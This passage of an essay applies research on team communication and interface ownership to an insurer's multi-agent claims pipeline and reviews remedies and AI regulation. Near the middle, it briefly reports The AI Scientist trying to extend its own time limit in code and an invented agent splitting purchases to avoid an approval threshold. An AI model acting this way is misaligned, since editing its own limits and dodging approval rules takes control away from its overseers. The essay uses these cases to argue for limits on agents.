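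Sosa and colleagues counted an interaction when one team asked another directly for technical information. They scored each one on a six-point scale combining frequency and importance, and treated any score above zero as contact. The insurer could use a narrower question, such as "In the past month, have you discussed with this team what its agent's output means?" Asking specifically about meaning matters because the Mars orbiter's two teams exchanged emails for months without discussing units.

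Asking both teams separately would help. If team C remembers a discussion about amounts and team B doesn't, the insurer has probably already found a problem.

The overlay then shows four unmatched interfaces: documents to fraud, intake to payment, orchestrator to fraud, and orchestrator to payment. Congruence, the share of dependencies that the responsible teams discuss, is 4/8, or 0.5. With only the seven dependencies on the diagram, it would have been 4/7, or 0.57. A less complete list can therefore produce a higher score, which is a good reason not to reward managers for the score alone.

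The four gaps all fall between the same two groups of teams. Teams A, B and E all talk to each other, and so do teams C and D, but nobody in the first group talks to anybody in the second. The insurer therefore has one communication problem, which may be easier to fix than four unrelated ones.

### Which gaps come first?

Reid and colleagues, in their 2025 report, suggest asking how far a harm could spread, how fast it would develop, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it could set off other failures. The insurer could turn some of this into a rough estimate:

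expected yearly loss = chance of a fault in a year × weekly loss × weeks before anyone notices

All the figures below are invented.

| Connection | Possible fault | Chance | Weekly loss | Weeks | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents to fraud | Guessed amounts hide doubtful claims | 30% | $10,000 | 20 | $60,000 |
| Intake to payment | Payouts go to the wrong account | 10% | $100,000 | 2 | $20,000 |
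| Orchestrator to payment | The insurer pays some claims twice | 20% | $50,000 | 1 | $10,000 |
| Orchestrator to fraud | Some claims skip the fraud check | 20% | $20,000 | 1 | $4,000 |

The connection from documents to fraud has the smallest weekly loss but the largest expected loss, because a fault there could continue for months. Customers who aren't paid will complain within days, but nobody complains when the insurer pays a doubtful claim.

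The top two connections account for $80,000 of the $94,000 expected loss, or 85%. Fixing the bottom two instead would raise congruence by the same amount but address only 15% of the loss.

The teams on either side shouldn't make these estimates alone. Engineers at Pratt & Whitney thought that many of the strong interfaces between groups were weak, and the insurer's teams could easily make the same mistake. The dollar figures will mostly be guesses, so how the estimates rank is more useful than the amounts.

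### Talking and owning need separate columns

Before the audit, only one connection had an owner, team D, which checked the fraud scores and could refuse them. Suppose the insurer now makes team C responsible for checking the amounts that arrive from the document agent and lets it hold back team B's releases. The insurer also gives team D the same duty and authority over the payment details from intake, and each pair of teams starts meeting every two weeks.

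| Connection | Teams talk, before | Teams talk, after | Owner, before | Owner, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake to documents | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Documents to fraud | No | Yes | None | Team C |
| Fraud to payment | Yes | Yes | Team D | Team D |
| Intake to payment | No | Yes | None | Team D |
| Orchestrator to intake | Yes | Yes | None | None |
| Orchestrator to documents | Yes | Yes | None | None |
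| Orchestrator to fraud | No | No | None | None |
| Orchestrator to payment | No | No | None | None |
| **Share** | **4/8 (0.5)** | **6/8 (0.75)** | **1/8 (0.125)** | **3/8 (0.375)** |

Congruence rises to 0.75, but five of the eight connections still have no owner. The teams in three of those five talk regularly, so an audit that checked only for communication would have missed the gaps.

The team named in the last column may have little authority if somebody else can overrule it. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* argues that role charts and lists of approvers don't show who has the final right to accept a remaining risk. The people who must approve a change may all answer to one manager who can override them. In other companies, a safety or compliance officer has a veto that nobody can normally waive. If the insurer's head of claims can overrule team C and release team B's change,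 the audit should record the head of claims as the person who accepts the risk.

The paper's example is an online shop whose order system uses "cancelled" both for orders that customers cancel and for orders that time out before payment. Coding agents can quickly add a separate "expired" status. But someone has to decide what happens if a payment arrives after the order has expired, and that decision affects both the people responsible for orders and those responsible for payments. If neither side can overrule the other, both must accept the change, according to the paper. Nobody has tested this theory yet, but the question "Who could overrule you?" is easy to add to a survey.

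The insurer can also test whether an owner does the job. Reid and colleagues recommend slipping known errors into work that people review and measuring how many they catch. Someone could submit an unreadable receipt and see whether team C notices that the amount was guessed and manages to hold the payout.

### The list goes stale

Agents can form new connections while they run. The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues describes networks in which departments deploy their own agents, which then find and negotiate with previously unknown agents.

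Suppose the insurer's payment agent starts asking the document agent for receipts, and the fraud agent starts asking the intake agent about customers' earlier claims. There are now ten dependencies, one for every pair of teams, and the teams have discussed six of them. Congruence falls from 0.75 to 0.6 even though no person has changed anything.

The insurer could update the dependency list from its logs every day and ask people only about new connections. It could also restrict agents to contacting others on an approved list, so that someone has to approve each new connection. That would keep the grid accurate but remove much of the benefit of letting agents find help on their own. The restriction seems worthwhile for payments, but probably not for an agent that searches internal manuals.

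Temporary agents are harder to track. Reid and colleagues warn that if a supervising agent stops, the agents it started may keep running with nobody in charge. They suggest passing the stop signal down to every agent below and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails.

Connections can also change without any new link appearing in the logs. According to the 2025 report, any agent needs retesting after a software update, because a new model version can alter how the whole system behaves. Sosa and colleagues advise managers to document the interfaces again for each new generation of a product. For agents, a new generation may arrive every few weeks.

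### What does each remedy cost, and does it work?

Having every team meet with every other team is practical only in a small company. Suppose each pair of teams holds a half-hour meeting every two weeks, with two people from each team. That takes 52 working hours a year per pair. Five teams (10 pairs) would spend 520 hours a year in these meetings, while 20 teams (190 pairs) would spend 9,880, about the working time of five full-time employees. If the 20 teams' agents averaged 1.6 dependencies each, as the insurer's do, only 32 pairs would need to meet, for a total of 1,664 hours. The audit therefore saves a large company far more time than a small one.

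An integration team reduces the number of contacts further because it needs one with each team instead of one for each pair of teams. But this concentrates the work in a few people. Pratt & Whitney's six integration teams took part in 257 of the 680 interactions that Sosa and colleagues recorded, or 38%. Even with these teams and a shared requirements document, the component teams did not discuss 39% of known interfaces. We can't tell how much higher that share would have been without them. For agents, the main advantage of an integration team is that it can understand a chain of several handoffs, which the two teams at any one handoff may not.

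Giving each interface one accountable owner costs less because an existing team can take on the duty, but it slows releases whenever the owner uses its authority to block one. Pratt & Whitney chose a similar approach for its next engine, but Sosa and colleagues don't report how it turned out.

*Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a framework from July 2026, has a similar rule built into its software, but the rule limits the number of accountable *agents*, so a pipeline with eight interfaces and one accountable agent would comply. The paper also tested whether it matters which agent has the accountable label. When the agents voted or debated, the software never used the label. In a method where the accountable agent writes the final answer, moving the label from one model to another changed which model wrote the answer, and this raised the average score from 0.34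 to 0.42 across three runs of only ten questions each. The result illustrates that an owner can't do much about work they never handle, though it isn't evidence about human accountability.

Reid and colleagues most strongly favor written interface contracts, which set fixed forms for handoffs. They call these forms one of the most effective technical investments a company can make. In their example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a trip to Sydney. The chatbot passes the request on as a sentence, and the booking agent treats the traveler as an executive leaving from head office. It books a business-class seat from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would find the airport and class fields empty and request the missing details.

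This example is illustrative and does not come from a trial. A form helps most when information is missing, and less when two teams understand a field differently. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that even a field called "deadline" can mean different things to the two sides. The insurer's form should therefore record whether the document agent read or guessed each amount, and the contract should specify who must agree before the meaning of that field changes. Somebody has to enforce the contract, so it works better alongside an owner than as a replacement for one.

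Redrawing the teams to fit the system would achieve little for the insurer, even though Pratt & Whitney's teams were much more likely to discuss interfaces within their own group. If managers divide five teams into a group of three and a group of two, the first group contains three pairs and the second contains one, so at most four of the eight dependencies can fall inside a group. At least four would cross the boundary, and four already do. Reorganizing helps when the agents form clusters with few connections between them, but in this pipeline nearly every agent depends on nearly every other. Teams that fit today's system too closely may also struggle when the design changes.

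Putting all five agents under one team removes the boundary. This may well be the simplest answer for a company with a handful of agents, as long as the team includes someone who understands fraud and someone who understands payments. But it doesn't guarantee that anyone checks the handoffs, and it can remove a useful separation. Reid and colleagues point out that companies have long prevented one person from both starting and approving an important action. An insurer may want one group of people to judge claims and another to release money.

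Nobody seems to have compared these remedies directly. The available evidence suggests that an insurer of this size would probably do best to give each of its most dangerous connections an owner and a written contract, and to keep its current departments. Partial mirroring, in which some people on each team learn how the neighboring agents work, would make those owners more effective. The case for an integration team would be much stronger at an insurer with 20 teams.

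### Advice for one organization and for several

Reid and colleagues work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research institute that prepared both of their reports with government support. The 2025 report covers agents within one organization and mainly explains how to identify and analyze risks. Its general advice for reducing those risks is to control what an agent can do instead of trying to perfect its reasoning. For example, an agent might need a person's approval before transferring money.

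Reid and colleagues illustrate the need for such limits with The AI Scientist, a system that runs its own experiments. When an experiment took longer than its creators allowed, the system sometimes tried to extend the time limit in the code instead of making the experiment faster. They also give an invented example of how an approval rule can fail. An agent that buys stock splits its orders into $9,999 purchases to stay under an approval threshold, so an owner who looked at one order at a time would see nothing wrong.

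The August 2026 framework separates the controls that one organization can use from those that several organizations need when their agents work together under shared rules.

| Purpose | One organization | Several organizations |
|---|---|---|
| Clear handoffs | Fixed forms for messages | Fixed forms and agreed definitions of key terms |
| Finding the cause | A log of all actions and handoffs | Signed records that the parties can join together |
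| Finding who is answerable | A named owner linked to each agent's identity | Identities that every party can verify |
| Testing | Tests of the whole system, with faults inserted at handoffs | Joint tests in a shared environment |
| Limiting damage | Authority to pause agents and undo their actions | Cancellation periods and rules for disputes |

Reid and colleagues leave each company to choose among these options. For a single organization, they assume that one authority controls the whole system and can apply every measure. That may be formally true of the insurer, but it doesn't settle which of its five teams should act. They count even a team with its own authority as an "organization", so where teams B and C can't overrule each other, the insurer should probably use measures from the right-hand column, starting with an agreed definition of "amount". Signed records seem excessive for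 colleagues in the same building.

Two pieces of official guidance on agents also appeared in 2026, IMDA's framework from Singapore and *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published with partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Reid and colleagues recommend both as guidance on single agents, but they also cite IMDA's framework for some measures that affect connections, such as tagging data with its origin as it moves between agents. This advice makes it easier for a company to trace a bad amount, but the company still has to decide who should have caught it.

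### What the law requires

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act covers responsibility along the "value chain", meaning the companies that supply, sell and use a high-risk AI system. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*, a company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on such a system or substantially modifies it. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the article also sets out responsibilities for third parties that supply AI systems, tools or services. The provider and the supplier must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, which is in effect a compulsory interface contract between companies.

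These duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into other products. These dates should also apply to Article 25, which the European Commission's *Article 25* lists among the obligations for high-risk systems. The Commission's list of AI Act guidelines includes one on value-chain responsibilities, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

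Article 25 doesn't cover the connection between teams B and C, because both belong to the same company. If the insurer bought its document agent from a vendor, the article could apply to that purchase, but only if the system counted as high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, so a pipeline that pays ordinary property claims probably isn't on it. CERRE notes that real value chains are often more complex than the roles the Act defines.

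Other parts of the Act deal more directly with a company's internal structure. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk systems to set out the responsibilities of managers and staff, and Article 26 requires companies that use these systems to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. This nearly matches the definition of an owner, but the duty applies to the system as a whole, so a company could appoint one competent person for the pipeline and never ask who checks each handoff. A more modest rule already applies to the insurer. Data Protection Report says companies must take measures to support AI literacy among staff who work with their systems, which might help team C understand a guessed amount but doesn't make anyone responsible for it.

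In the United States, California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Illinois has a similar law that also requires independent audits from 2028. None of the three laws covers an insurer that only uses such models. An auditor at a developer could ask who was supposed to watch a shared service that test agents write to, but publishing a framework or reporting an incident doesn't by itself assign an owner to that connection.
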